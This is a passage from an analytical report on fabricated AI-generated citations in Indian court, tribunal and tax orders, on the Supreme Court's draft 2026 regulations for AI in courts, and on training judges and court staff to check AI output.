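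India could take a middle course and let an appeal court uphold an order if it can support the result with its own reasons, which both sides have had a chance to answer. In the Essel case, that would have meant a hearing on clause 8, which the appellate tribunal had already held.

### Tax and customs officers

The bench opened its July judgment by noting that a tribunal had "yet again" relied on invented material. In an earlier case, *Buckeye Trust*, the Bengaluru bench of the income tax appeal tribunal withdrew a December 2024 order that had cited non-existent rulings. Most of the other known cases come from tax and customs offices, whose officers decide disputes and impose penalties much as a tribunal does.

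| Decision | Who introduced the error | Who caught it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs penalty in the diamond case, Surat | The customs officer | The man he had penalised | Supreme Court cancelled it |
| Tax appeal by the Employees Provident Fund Organization | An inspector, whose citations the officer copied | The organisation | Delhi High Court set it aside |
| State tax order against Faiz Enterprise, Gujarat | A probationary officer who drafted with AI | Apparently the firm, in its court challenge | Gujarat High Court set it aside |
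| Tax order against Marhabba Overseas, Gujarat | The commissioner | The company | Gujarat High Court granted interim relief |
| Customs order against Quanta Logistics, Mumbai | The customs commissioner | The company | Bombay High Court quashed it by consent |

In the provident fund case, the officer cited six decisions that did not exist. He explained that he had a heavy workload and had copied what his inspector gave him, according to Kanoi (2026), in *Delhi HC Sets Aside CIT(A) Order for Relying on Hallucinated Judicial Citations*. The High Court's researchers could not find the cases, and the judges then sent for the law books to check. The judges said that an order founded on a non-existent judgment is a nullity.

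The errors in Marhabba were subtler. Bhandari reports that the Gujarat High Court thought the commissioner had followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments. Taxo.online describes what appears to be the same case, in which the cited rulings were real but addressed unrelated questions, and one was attributed to the wrong court.

Quanta Logistics asked the customs department for copies of the two Supreme Court judgments that the department had cited in its order. The department couldn't provide them, according to *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (Joshi, 2026). Its commissioner had made the order on 11 August 2026, forty days after the Supreme Court declared zero tolerance.

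Gujarat's tax department gave the most useful response. After the Faiz Enterprise case reached the High Court, the department told its officers to verify every AI-supplied authority from a primary official source and check that it is still good law. If an AI tool has paraphrased a ruling, the officer must find and reproduce the original paragraph, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026). The High Court made any violation a contempt of court. Finding the original paragraphs would have exposed all six passages in the Essel order, including the two with correct citations. The probationary officer, who blamed his inexperience, attended a course on drafting with AI after the mistake.

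### Why the known cases give no failure rate

In all five cases in the table, the person who stood to lose from the decision seems to have caught the error. Colleagues and superiors may catch other errors, but if a supervisor strikes out an invented case before the officer signs, there is no court challenge or news report. The known cases are those in which every earlier check failed and somebody had the money and motive to keep looking. Someone with ₹425 crore at stake will pay a lawyer to check the citations, but few people will do that over a small tax bill.

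Errors like this are also counted late. The OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, dates from July 2026, 22 months after the tribunal signed its order. Any total for 2024 compiled at the end of that year would have missed the case.

A count can also include the same case twice or treat two cases as one. Justice Pratibha Singh gave the example of a tax order in which three of the four or five decisions cited were fictitious. She may have been misremembering the provident fund case or describing a different one.

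The largest collection is Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in courts around the world, which had more than 1,247 cases by early 2026, according to Law and Other Things. New cases rose from about two a week before spring 2025 to two or three a day by the end of that year. Part of this seven- to tenfold rise must be real, but lawyers also learned to look for fakes during those months, and judges learned to write about them. *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant Not Just In India* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court called fake citations a rampant "menace" in March 2026. The court may be right, but nobody can put a percentage on how common they are.

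Two states could each report ten incidents a year even if one had four times as many faulty orders as the other. One might have 200 faulty orders, of which one in twenty is discovered, and the other 50, of which one in five is. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of orders for which somebody used AI, which no Indian court or tax department has published. The disclosure and incident-reporting duties in the draft national regulations could eventually help with both the incident count and this total.

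A court could get a usable estimate much sooner by looking up every citation in 400 randomly chosen recent orders. At five citations per order and ten minutes per citation, this would take one person about 333 hours, or eight weeks of work. Checking the quoted passages would take longer. Repeating the exercise with orders from 2021, before chatbots were in common use, would show how many wrong citations judges and officials produced without them.

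## The draft national regulations of 2026

The Supreme Court released its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* a month before it cancelled the two Essel decisions. Justice Narasimha sat on the Essel bench and also chairs the committee behind the draft, according to LiveLaw. The draft requires a person to check AI output in almost every use it permits, but lets that person skip the check by writing down a reason.

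The 57 regulations would cover the Supreme Court, the High Courts, trial courts, tribunals and the statutory commissions that decide disputes. They would apply to the trial judge in Vijayawada and the insolvency tribunal in Mumbai, but probably not to the tax and customs officers behind most of the other known fake citations, since an officer who imposes a penalty is neither a court nor a tribunal. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) describes a wider gap of the same kind. The draft governs only the courts' own systems, but police departments, forensic laboratories and tax authorities can use AI to produce reports that later reach a judge. Anyone who files such a report would still have to disclose AI's role in it.

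### From the white paper to the draft

Bhaskar and colleagues finished the Court's white paper on AI in November 2025. It is not binding, but it advises courts to presume that AI output may contain errors and not to rely on it until a qualified expert in the subject has reviewed it thoroughly. The white paper cites Stanford research on AI products sold to lawyers, which found that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's research tool more than 34 per cent. That research dates from 2024, and newer versions may well do better. Nobody has published comparable figures for the Indian courts' own tools.

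A month later the Court heard *Kartikeya Rawal v. Union of India*, the petition for regulation of AI. At that hearing, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that judges must cross-check. The national rules came from the Court's AI Committee rather than from a judgment in that case. A judgment on the law would bind every other court, but it is doubtful whether a committee's regulations could.

The draft loosens some of the white paper's advice, so National Law University, Jodhpur is only partly right to describe it as turning that advice into enforceable rules.

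| Question | White paper, November 2025 | Draft regulations, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone verify the output? | Yes, all of it, before anyone relies on it | Yes, with reasonable care and two exceptions |
| Who checks a translation? | A qualified translator or the user | A human, with no stated qualification |
| May AI check AI? | Not one generative tool with another | AI may be used for "citation verification" |
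| What goes on record? | Every use, with the tool and the human check | Approved tools, audits, incidents, and a declaration of each use in an unpublished format |
| May AI predict who will reoffend? | With caution, as a high-risk use | Never |

The third row is not necessarily a contradiction, because a program that looks up a citation in an official database and reports whether the case is there does not generate anything. Such a program would have exposed all four citations in Vijayawada. But the draft doesn't limit citation checking to such programs. A court could approve a chatbot for the job, and a judge who asked the chatbot whether the five cases it had supplied were genuine would be following the rules.

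### Who checks, and who can say no

Regulation 3 defines human-in-the-loop to include mandatory review and verification as well as final authority and responsibility. Regulation 8 makes an officer who takes a decision with AI's help solely accountable for it. The officer cannot excuse a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision" by blaming a hallucination or a "black box", a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. The word "palpably" may protect some careless judges. The High Court found the Vijayawada judge's order correct in law, so it isn't clear that this rule would have covered her case.

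Regulation 19 lists the permitted uses. Each needs prior written approval and oversight by Designated Officers nominated by the court. A Designated Officer is a judge or court official who supervises one AI tool, verifies its output and answers for its use. A Designated Officer must also certify that a transcript is accurate, and a human must verify that a translation is faithful to the original. Legal research has no further condition.

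Mishra, Narain and colleagues at Jawaharlal Nehru University argue in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that this leaves legal research without human oversight, although research feeds directly into decisions. They seem to have overlooked the regulation's opening words, which apply to every use on the list. They also object, more convincingly, that the draft sets no standard for the check, so someone could certify a text as accurate after reading it for three minutes, without comparing it with the recording.

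They also doubt that a human in the loop is enough of a safeguard. They expect that people will come to accept the output by default, and that their signatures will mainly make automated results look legitimate. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Court, makes a similar point about judges and staff with heavy workloads. No definition can prevent this, but a regulation could set a minimum amount of checking, such as replaying ten minutes of every recorded hour. The draft contains no such requirement.

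Regulation 40 is better because it gives the supervising officer full discretion to accept, change or reject what the tool produces. A junior registry official who disagrees with a defect-detection tool would have a written rule to point to, which she lacks now. But the rule protects only the nominated officer. A stenographer who notices a wrong word but has not been nominated would still depend on someone senior listening to her.

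### Two ways around verification

Regulation 8 requires "reasonable care" to verify AI outputs before use. This is a little softer than Supreme Court Observer's summary, which says that someone must verify every output unless an officer records reasons for not doing so. The exception is very broad, because the officer responsible for using the tool may dispense with verification "for reasons to be recorded in writing" and the draft doesn't limit those reasons.

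There is a decent case for some exception. A prisoner might apply for urgent release on a Friday evening with a medical report in Bengali, which nobody in the courthouse reads. According to the machine translation, he needs insulin twice a day. A sensible judge would act on the translation and have someone check it on Monday. If the rule allowed no exceptions, she would have to either delay or pretend that someone had checked the translation, whereas giving a written reason for an exception would at least leave a record.

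But "heavy workload" would also count as a reason, and the income tax officer gave it for copying six invented decisions from his inspector. National Law University, Jodhpur wants the committee to delete the exception, arguing that overburdened officers will use it to clear cases. In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* (Alternative Law Forum), Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R propose keeping it but confining it to limited grounds set out in the regulations. Limiting the exception seems better than deleting it. The grounds could be urgency or trivial stakes, with a duty to verify afterwards. Someone should also count how often officers use the exception, which the draft doesn't require.

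The exception may already be useless for precedents. The Court's July ruling in the Essel case requires courts to set aside any decision that relies on fake precedents, with no exemption for a judge who recorded why she had not checked them. A judge could therefore comply with the draft and still have her order set aside on appeal.

The exception also seems inconsistent with regulation 56, which lets a Chief Justice relax most of the rules for a particular court or tool, but not in a way that violates the general principles in the draft's second chapter, which include the duty to verify. A Chief Justice therefore probably could not suspend verification for a single courtroom, even though the exception lets any officer there skip it by writing a sentence.

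The second exception covers tools that courts use only for administrative work. Each court's AI Committee would have a support office called the AI Secretariat. If the Secretariat certifies that such a tool has "established reliability", the whole class of its output counts as verified, and nobody has to check individual items beforehand. This makes sense for a program that prints names and dates from a database onto thousands of summonses, because checking each one would take more work than the program saves.

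The draft's broad category of administrative work creates a difficulty because it includes checking filings for defects and deciding which cases the court will hear on which day. According to LiveLaw, SCAORA argues that these tasks can substantially affect litigants' rights, and wants limits on AI in administrative work that materially influences the outcome of cases. A tenant facing eviction on Thursday, for instance, could lose her home before the court heard her application if the listing software scheduled it for the following week.

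The draft also sets no maximum error rate for certification. If a certified tool misread one filing in a hundred, a registry with 50,000 filings a year would have 500 misread without anyone breaking a rule. Certification could still work if it required staff to check a sample by hand regularly, and lapsed when they found too many errors.

### "Solely" and the ban on risk scores

Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions, which no authority may relax. One bans any judgment, order or finding based "solely" on AI-generated information, data or analysis. Another requires a human in the loop whenever AI helps decide a case or choose a sentence, and treats the AI's output as advice for the judge to evaluate independently.

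A judge might have forty bounced-cheque cases in a day and use an approved tool to summarise the pleadings and list the relevant precedents in each. She might read each summary for two minutes, find it persuasive and write a short order that follows it, without opening the pleadings. The order would not rest solely on AI, because she read the summary, thought about it and decided. A lawyer could argue that two minutes is not an independent evaluation, but he would have trouble proving how she spent that time.

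The draft's ban on decisions based "solely" on AI at least sets a line that courts can apply. If the draft used the stricter word "mainly", an appeal court would have to measure how much the judge had relied on the software, and every losing party from a courtroom with machine transcription could raise the issue.

National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that any order relying on AI output must show that a human independently applied the law to the facts. Judges could meet this requirement with a stock sentence, but reasons that address each side's arguments, like those in the second Essel order, would be harder to fake. An appeal court can test such reasons without knowing what software the judge used. Mishra and colleagues similarly write that a judgment's validity should rest on its own legal reasoning, whether or not AI helped to prepare it.

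The draft's clearest rule bars courts from using AI to score how likely a person is to flee, reoffend or deserve bail, or to rate a witness's credibility. The white paper describes *State v. Loomis*, the American case that made such risk scores notorious. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report in which a commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the program's method was secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court warned that COMPAS might unfairly classify minority offenders as higher risk.

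Human checking is of little use against a risk score. A judge can compare a transcript with a recording and a citation with a law report, but she has nothing to compare with a prediction that a man will offend next year. If she rejects it, she is only substituting her own guess. Without good evidence from Indian courts, a ban is the safer choice, although judges already make such guesses in every bail hearing and a well-tested score might prove fairer somewhere than a tired judge's hunch.

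Another prohibition may go too far. It bars any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system from court processes that may materially affect a person's rights. Large language models are opaque in this sense, and a list of precedents they produce can affect who wins. Read literally, the prohibition would outlaw the AI-assisted legal research that regulation 19 permits. But regulation 7 allows opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny". SCAORA calls this a contradiction and wants a ban on black-box systems in high-risk work, while National Law University, Jodhpur would require full explanations only for tools that affect decisions or liberty.

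For most checks, a law clerk needs to know which paragraph the software relied on, so that she can read it. She doesn't need to know how the model works or why it picked the case. A rule that every research summary must link to its source would be easier to meet than a rule about explainability, and it would catch more errors.

### A translated judgment and a research note

Suppose the Supreme Court decides a land case in favour of a farmer from Tamil Nadu, and its translation tool, SUVAS, translates the judgment into Tamil. Suppose also that a High Court law clerk uses an approved AI tool to prepare a two-page note for her judge, with five precedents on adverse possession, the rule that a long-term occupier can sometimes become the owner. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would divide the work roughly as follows.

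| | The Tamil translation | The research note |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tool | A new Apex Body of judges and experts at the Supreme Court | The High Court's AI Committee |
| Who supervises its use | An officer whom the Court nominates | An officer whom the High Court nominates |
| Who checks this document | A human, probably a paid vetter | The nominated officer on paper, the clerk or judge in practice |
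| What the check must cover | Accuracy and fidelity to the English | Accuracy, with reasonable care |
| Who answers for an error | The nominated officer | The judge, for her decision |

The person who answers for checking a translation may well be unable to check it himself. Most of the Supreme Court's vetters are outsiders, such as retired judges and advocates, but a Designated Officer must be a judicial officer or a court official. A registrar in New Delhi could be responsible for translations into eighteen languages, most of which he cannot read. He would have to trust the vetter, and the draft doesn't require the vetter to sign anything.

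The draft also leaves some doubt about whether anyone has to check the translation. It treats everything a court does apart from deciding disputes as administrative, and translation may qualify because the Court translates the judgment after deciding the case. If the AI Secretariat certified SUVAS as reliable, the class exception might then apply. But Regulation 19 separately requires human verification of translations, and a lawyer would argue that this specific rule prevails over the general exception. The committee could settle this by explicitly excluding translations from the exception.

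If the Tamil version reads "the appeal is permitted" where the Court wrote that the appeal was allowed, the farmer may think he still has a case to fight. The supervising officer must report the mistake to the AI Secretariat as soon as he learns of it, if it has potential legal consequences. The officer could decide that the mistake has no such consequences, because the English text remains the judgment.

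The research note has the opposite problem, since it clearly must be checked but it is unclear by whom. One Designated Officer cannot verify every note that forty judges' chambers produce in a day. The work will fall to the clerk, but the draft gives her no specific duties. The white paper gives law clerks far more exact instructions, but they are only advice. The draft requires the clerk or the judge to take reasonable care that the output is accurate. A careful reader would take that to include opening all five cases, but someone in a hurry might stop after finding their names in a search.

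An accurate note can also be incomplete. If the tool left out a later ruling that overturned one of the five precedents, the parties' lawyers are most likely to know about it. They could point it out if the judge told them before deciding which cases she was relying on.

### Telling the parties

Regulation 43 comes close to requiring that. It requires courts to inform the parties in good time when an AI tool materially assists in work that may affect the proceedings, and this applies to every permitted use, including research. The regulation doesn't specify whether courts must tell the parties only that the judge used AI or also show them what it produced. A notice saying only that "the court has used an AI research tool" would not have given the lawyers in Vijayawada anything to look up.

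The details depend on two forms, one for lawyers and one for courts, which the draft cites as Annexures I and II but the committee didn't publish. Mishra and colleagues want the committee to release both and allow another round of comments. They also want judges to disclose the AI's output and whether they followed it, without having to justify a departure from it. That would be useful to an appeal court, but it may conflict with the draft's prohibition on compromising the confidentiality of judicial deliberations. The white paper's suggestion that judges cite the prompt where relevant raises the same problem, because a prompt such as "find me authority for refusing this injunction" shows which way the judge was leaning. A form that names the tool, the authorities taken from it and the person who checked them would avoid most of this problem.

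The disclosure rule for lawyers has been more controversial. The draft would require anyone who uses AI to prepare a pleading, document or piece of evidence to declare it when filing. SCAORA calls this unjustified, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. It argues that advocates already answer for everything they file, that routine disclosure is impractical, and that it could prejudice the judge against their clients. It proposes that advocates instead certify that they have personally verified every citation, precedent and statute.

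SCAORA's version is better for citations. Most legal software will soon contain some AI, so nearly every filing would carry the declaration and judges would stop reading it. A certificate of verification addresses the problem of unchecked citations, and it applies equally to a fake citation that a junior copied from an old brief. It doesn't help with an AI-translated contract or an enhanced photograph, where the other side has good reason to want to know that software was used. The committee could use the certificate for citations and keep disclosure for evidence.

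### Audits from the inside

Every court AI tool would need a technical, legal and ethical audit at least once a year. Regulation 38 would require courts to conduct these audits "in-house" and bar them from sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party for an audit outside court premises. Court files contain the names of rape victims and children, and a leak would seriously violate their privacy. Letting the government, the country's largest litigant, inspect the judges' software also raises a constitutional concern.

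Much of the same hierarchy builds, approves and audits the tools. Two of the Apex Body's committees have a mandate to "innovate, develop and deploy" AI, and Mishra and colleagues argue that a body cannot independently oversee systems it builds. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R doubt that court staff will have the expertise to evaluate complex private systems.

A practical answer from National Law University, Jodhpur is to separate access to source code from tests of how a tool behaves. Vetted outsiders could then test a tool without seeing its code. Some tests wouldn't require vetting, because the Supreme Court's judgments and their translations are already on a public website. A university could already compare two hundred Tamil translations with the English and publish the errors. The draft's wording may also leave room for outside auditors who work on court premises, though "in-house" suggests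 that the committee didn't intend this.

A yearly audit may also come too late. Suppliers of cloud-based AI can change the underlying model at any time, so the tool a court audited in January may run on a different model by March. The university suggests that any significant change should cancel the approval and trigger a quick reassessment. That could become burdensome if every small update counted as significant, but rerunning a fixed set of test documents would take little time.

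Between audits, the draft relies on an incident database. The officer supervising a tool must immediately report any malfunction, error or bias with potential legal consequences, and each High Court must share its findings with the others. If Kerala's High Court found that a transcription tool was dropping the ending that means "not", a court elsewhere using the same tool would learn of it. Courts would also have to publish a yearly report listing their AI systems, audit outcomes and incidents, an improvement on Kerala, where audits are not published.

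However, the officer who must report an error is often the one who should have caught it. The definition of an incident also requires harm, disruption or a substantial risk of harm. A clerk who finds an invented case in a research note and deletes it has prevented the harm, so she would probably report nothing. The database would then fill up with errors that got past the check, and the courts would not know how many the check had caught. A one-line log of each correction would let them count these, and supervisors could also see which tools are never corrected by their users.

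Regulation 52 lets a party harmed by AI apply to the court for relief, but only if the harm came from one of the nine prohibited uses, which don't include skipping verification. The defendants in Vijayawada might have qualified because the judge's chatbot was "undisclosed", but they would have had to apply to the court that used it. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes extending the remedy to any breach of the regulations and sending complaints about a court's own AI use to a higher court. Parties can still bring an ordinary appeal whether or not Regulation 52 applies.

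### Training without a test

Judges, advocates and court staff who must use or interact with AI at work "shall receive regular, structured training". The training must cover data protection, what the tools can and cannot do, how to spot hallucinations and bias, and how to report an incident. It must also be offered in the district courts, in a way that allows for India's many languages. Each High Court would draw up a yearly calendar, and its AI Committee would review the programmes every two years.

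The list of training subjects is good, but the draft sets no minimum number of hours, requires no test, and allows judges and clerks to use a tool without training. A High Court could comply by holding a one-hour webinar. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the provision covers judges who try a chatbot out of curiosity rather than because their duties require it, though they may need the training most.

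The drafters had reasons to leave the training requirement open. A clerk who prints machine-generated notices needs twenty minutes of instruction and a judge who reads AI summaries needs much more, so a single minimum would suit neither. Thousands of courtrooms already use transcription software, and requiring everyone to pass a test before using it would send judges back to writing depositions by hand. Staff can also attend a compulsory number of hours without learning anything.

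Testing only Designated Officers would avoid most of these drawbacks. There would be far fewer of them than users, and the draft makes them answerable for the tool. Before taking up the post, an officer could be required to find most of the errors planted in ten pages of output. The results would also give the court some evidence of whether its checking works.

### A presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 requires every court to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delay or makes administration more efficient. The presumption favours responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise, and anyone who restricts or refuses to permit a tool must record reasons. Under Regulation 17, courts should prefer adoption to restraint, other things being equal.

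Mishra and colleagues argue that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Refusing a tool requires a written defence but approving one doesn't, and people harmed by a tool would have to show the harm. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the committee to revoke regulation 16, since no published study shows that AI improves judicial outcomes in India. They want it to begin with pilots in a few courts. SCAORA also favours a phased introduction, starting with audits of the Supreme Court's existing tools.

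Others support the presumption. National Law University, Jodhpur praises regulation 17 as a constructive approach, and *CAAS Suggests Changes to Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations* (Saima, 2026) reports that an association of chartered accountants in Surat welcomed both provisions. The judge in Patna who wrote testimony by hand because he had no stenographer is a good argument for their view. Not adopting a tool does real harm, but nobody files an incident report about it, and an official who rejects every tool never has to explain why cases waited another year.

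The critics may also overstate the regulation's effect. A court must seek out tools that "demonstrably" help, so someone should first have to show that they do, and no tool can be approved without a technical and ethical impact assessment. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R read the regulation as requiring officers to use AI unless they record reasons for not using it, but the phrase "refusal to permit" fits an authority that blocks a tool better than a judge who prefers to do her own research. The regulation should be explicit about this, because a trial judge whose High Court controls her promotion may not want to risk declining to use AI while the meaning is unclear.

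The presumption is most harmful when combined with the verification exceptions. A court in a hurry can adopt a tool, certify it and stop checking individual items, and the draft favours the court at each step. Requiring a published error rate before any tool leaves its pilot would give the word "demonstrably" a concrete meaning. The Supreme Court of India's draft already provides for testing in a controlled environment but makes it optional.

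### Still a draft, and perhaps not binding

Public comments closed on 15 July 2026. LiveLaw reported that when SCAORA presented its report that month, Justice Narasimha assured it that the committee would deliberate extensively on the draft in the coming weeks. Jagran still called the rules a draft on 24 November, and there has been no sign of a final version since. As of early December 2026, the rules almost certainly bind no court in India, so judges have to follow the Supreme Court's rulings on fake precedents and, in Kerala and Gujarat, those states' own policies.

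Even a final version of the regulations might not bind the High Courts. The draft doesn't name the legal power behind it. SCAORA notes, as do Mishra and colleagues, that Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, and that the High Courts have separate powers over theirs. Mishra and colleagues suggest formal rules for the Supreme Court and a model text that each High Court can adopt, which is how the Court's e-Committee handled live-streaming hearings.

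The draft already moves partly in that direction, since it would take effect in each state only when the High Court's Chief Justice notifies it. Each Chief Justice may also choose different dates for different provisions, so a High Court could bring the presumption in favour of AI into force before the audits. National Law University, Jodhpur wants a deadline of 24 months, because it fears that lawyers in one state could otherwise have AI translation and administrative services while litigants in another still depended on manual procedures. A deadline would make the rules more uniform, but it would also make it more important to settle who has the power to set one.

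## Training, digital skills and time to check among judges and court staff

Courts could begin the training that the draft regulations call for before the text is final, because the Supreme Court's e-Committee and the state judicial academies already teach thousands of judges, court staff and lawyers in most months. But nearly all of this teaching concerns court software, e-filing and cyber law, and very little covers how AI tools fail.

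### Who attends the courses, and what they learn

The e-Committee and the academies ran 43 programmes for 21,017 people in December 2025 (*e-Committee Newsletter, December 2025*, e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, 2025). Their programmes had 18,377 participants in August (*e-Committee Newsletter, August 2025*, 2025) and 10,105 in September (*e-Committee Newsletter, September 2025*, 2025). These totals include many people who don't work for a court. More than a quarter of December's participants were lawyers and lawyers' clerks in the state of Maharashtra.

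May 2026 was quieter, with 3,284 participants, but for that month the e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, published a full list of courses and audiences. Adding up the entries gives this breakdown:

| Group | Participants | What the courses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Judges of the district judiciary | 346 | Cyber law, digital evidence, case-management software |
| Process servers, administrative heads and their offices | 1,068 | Court software, file management, word processing |
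| Record-room, copying and clerical staff | 874 | Digitising records |
| High Court staff | 209 | E-filing, video hearings, digitisation |
| Technical staff | 15 | Hardware, networks, data |
| Lawyers and their clerks | 768 | E-filing and basic computer skills |
| New trainers | 4 | How to train others |

None of the 27 entries has AI in its title. About one participant in ten was a judge, and the judges' courses varied greatly in length. In Uttar Pradesh, 142 judges spent five days on cyber law and digital evidence, while in Jharkhand, 134 civil judges had a one-hour online session on case-management software.

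Training in cyber law prepares judges to assess other people's digital evidence, but not the output of tools they use themselves. In mid-March 2026, less than three weeks after the Supreme Court took up the Vijayawada order, the judicial academy in the same state, Andhra Pradesh, taught 62 newly recruited judges. According to the e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, a cyber-crime inspector and a retired police officer led the sessions, which covered cross-border offences, digital evidence and "digital arrests", a fraud in which callers pose as police. The published description of the course doesn't mention invented precedents, though the lecturers may have. A new civil judge in the state was at least as likely to need a lesson on invented precedents as one on internet fraud.

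### The few courses on AI

The National Judicial Academy in Bhopal, which trains judges from all over India, held a workshop for High Court judges in December 2024 with sessions on AI in the courtroom, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. In April 2025, trial judges began training in the use of AI tools to process case information and past orders in routine cases. Only press reports describe this programme, so its length, content and attendance are unknown. As of March 2026, the School had found no public evidence of dedicated training for judges in detecting deepfakes.

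Some state academies have held their own events. The contents page of the *e-Committee Newsletter, November 2025* (2025) lists a programme for judges in Karnataka on "ICT, AI & Contemporary Practices". Karnataka's academy also hosted a one-day seminar on AI and dispute resolution on 21 March 2026, according to Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026).

The Delhi Judicial Academy's 2026 calendar lists "Artificial Intelligence: Transforming the Legal Landscape" as an optional course. It lasts one day, 20 March, according to the academy's notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Optional courses tend to attract judges who are already interested in the subject, and a judge who had never tried an AI tool, like the one in Vijayawada, would have had no particular reason to sign up.

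Other Delhi courses have touched on AI. About 70 judicial officers attended a talk on cyber safety and data protection "in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in April 2026, according to the Delhi State Legal Services Authority. The Delhi Judicial Academy reports that a two-day course on commercial law in February included AI in a session that also covered electronic evidence and two court databases. That session probably left little time to explain how chatbots make up citations.

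Chief Justice Surya Kant has said that judicial academies must go beyond basic digital literacy and give people a deeper understanding of AI, according to Bar and Bench's *Training for judges must go beyond basic digital literacy, include AI knowledge*.

### Attendance without a test

The e-Committee's table for May lists the dates, academy, title, audience and number of participants. It does not list hours, language of instruction or test results, and no published results show what participants learned. The language of instruction matters because the trial courts work in more than a dozen languages, and a clerk who understands only half of an English lecture is still counted as a participant.

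In its newsletters, the e-Committee sometimes treats attendance as proof of skill. On 4 April 2026, trainers in Andhra Pradesh taught 2,280 court managers, process servers and administrative staff in one day, and the e-Committee wrote that this left the backbone of the district judiciary "fully digitally literate". Two weeks later, 1,854 staff in Punjab and Haryana joined an online course given by two system officers. Lectures on that scale are a cheap way to announce a new version of the software, but two instructors can't watch 1,854 people use it.

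The Supreme Court's research centre and the National Judicial Academy could design a test of how well judges check citations. They have already worked together on a study of teaching methods, *Rethinking Judicial Education* (Pritam, Jan and colleagues, 2024). A simple test would give each judge half an hour with the usual databases to check ten citations, including two invented cases and one real case that doesn't support the point. The academy and the judges would learn more from the scores than from attendance records.

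The training system's reach is still an advantage. Under the second phase of eCourts, courses reached 167,735 people, including 69,862 court and technical staff, according to CIO Insider. The system reached this many people by training some staff to teach the others. If the e-Committee added an hour on AI errors to the course for trainers, the lesson could reach most courts within a few months.

### Stenographers, translators and registry staff

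About nine in ten of the court staff who took courses in May 2026 were process servers, administrators, or people who keep, copy and scan records. They need to know their software, but few of them will check a transcript, a translation or a list of precedents. Judges need different courses from the staff who will do that checking, and those staff also need different courses from each other.

Stenographers already have the main skill for checking a machine transcript, which is listening closely to speech and writing it down. They also need the audio and training in which mistakes the software makes, such as dropping a negative. The only training in the May newsletter specifically for stenographers and private secretaries was in Meghalaya, where they learned to add QR codes to court orders. The codes help people confirm that an order is authentic, but confirming that a document is authentic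 doesn't catch transcription errors, such as a wrong verb in a deposition.

Translators don't appear in the May table. Many of the people who vet the Supreme Court's translations aren't court employees, so courses for staff might miss them anyway. They know the languages, but they may not know that software can write a smooth sentence with the wrong legal meaning, whereas a weak human translator writes awkward sentences that invite correction. Half a day comparing such smooth sentences with the English would probably help them more than another course on e-filing.

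Registry staff get more training. In May, academies gave refresher courses to 176 High Court registry staff in Gujarat, Jharkhand and Tripura. The Gujarat course covered hardware, operating systems, court software, e-filing, video hearings, servers and digitisation in half a day. These officials will need some of these skills when the filing-defect tool reaches them. They will also need practice with defective petitions that the tool has failed to flag, because officials who see only its correct flags will also come to trust it when it flags nothing.

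### What surveys have measured

No one appears to have published a representative survey of what Indian judges or court staff know about AI. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab interviewed judges, court staff, legal technology founders and academics, and found that many judges and staff experiment with free tools. This is a well-informed impression, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage who do.

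The nearest figures come from four surveys of other groups. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, asked people in justice systems around the world about AI and reported the results in *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024). The Indian legal publisher Manupatra surveyed Indian lawyers and students for its *Survey Report on Adoption of AI in the Indian Legal Landscape*. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) studied Indian law students. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of US federal judges.

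| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Over 500 people in 96 countries, late 2023 | Have you used AI tools for work? | 44% had |
| UNESCO | The same people | Has your organisation issued guidelines or given AI training? | 9% said yes |
| Manupatra | 227 people in India, 9–19 May 2025 | Have you used AI tools in the past year? | Nearly 60% had |
| Manupatra | The same people | Do you fully trust AI output without human verification? | 4.1% did |
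| *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* | Indian law students, published August 2026 | Has your institution trained you? | A "training gap" of 71.1% |
| LawNext | 112 US federal judges, December 2025 | Do you use AI in judicial work? | 61.6% did, 5.4% daily |

The UNESCO figures, including the 44 per cent, are global, but people often quote them as if they described India. ThePrint's *UNDP-commissioned report flags ‘shadow use’ of AI in India’s legal sector* (2026) went online still containing an editor's query about whether the 44 per cent was for India or the world. According to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, there were more than 500 respondents in 96 countries, an average of five or six per country. The respondents included prosecutors as well as judges.

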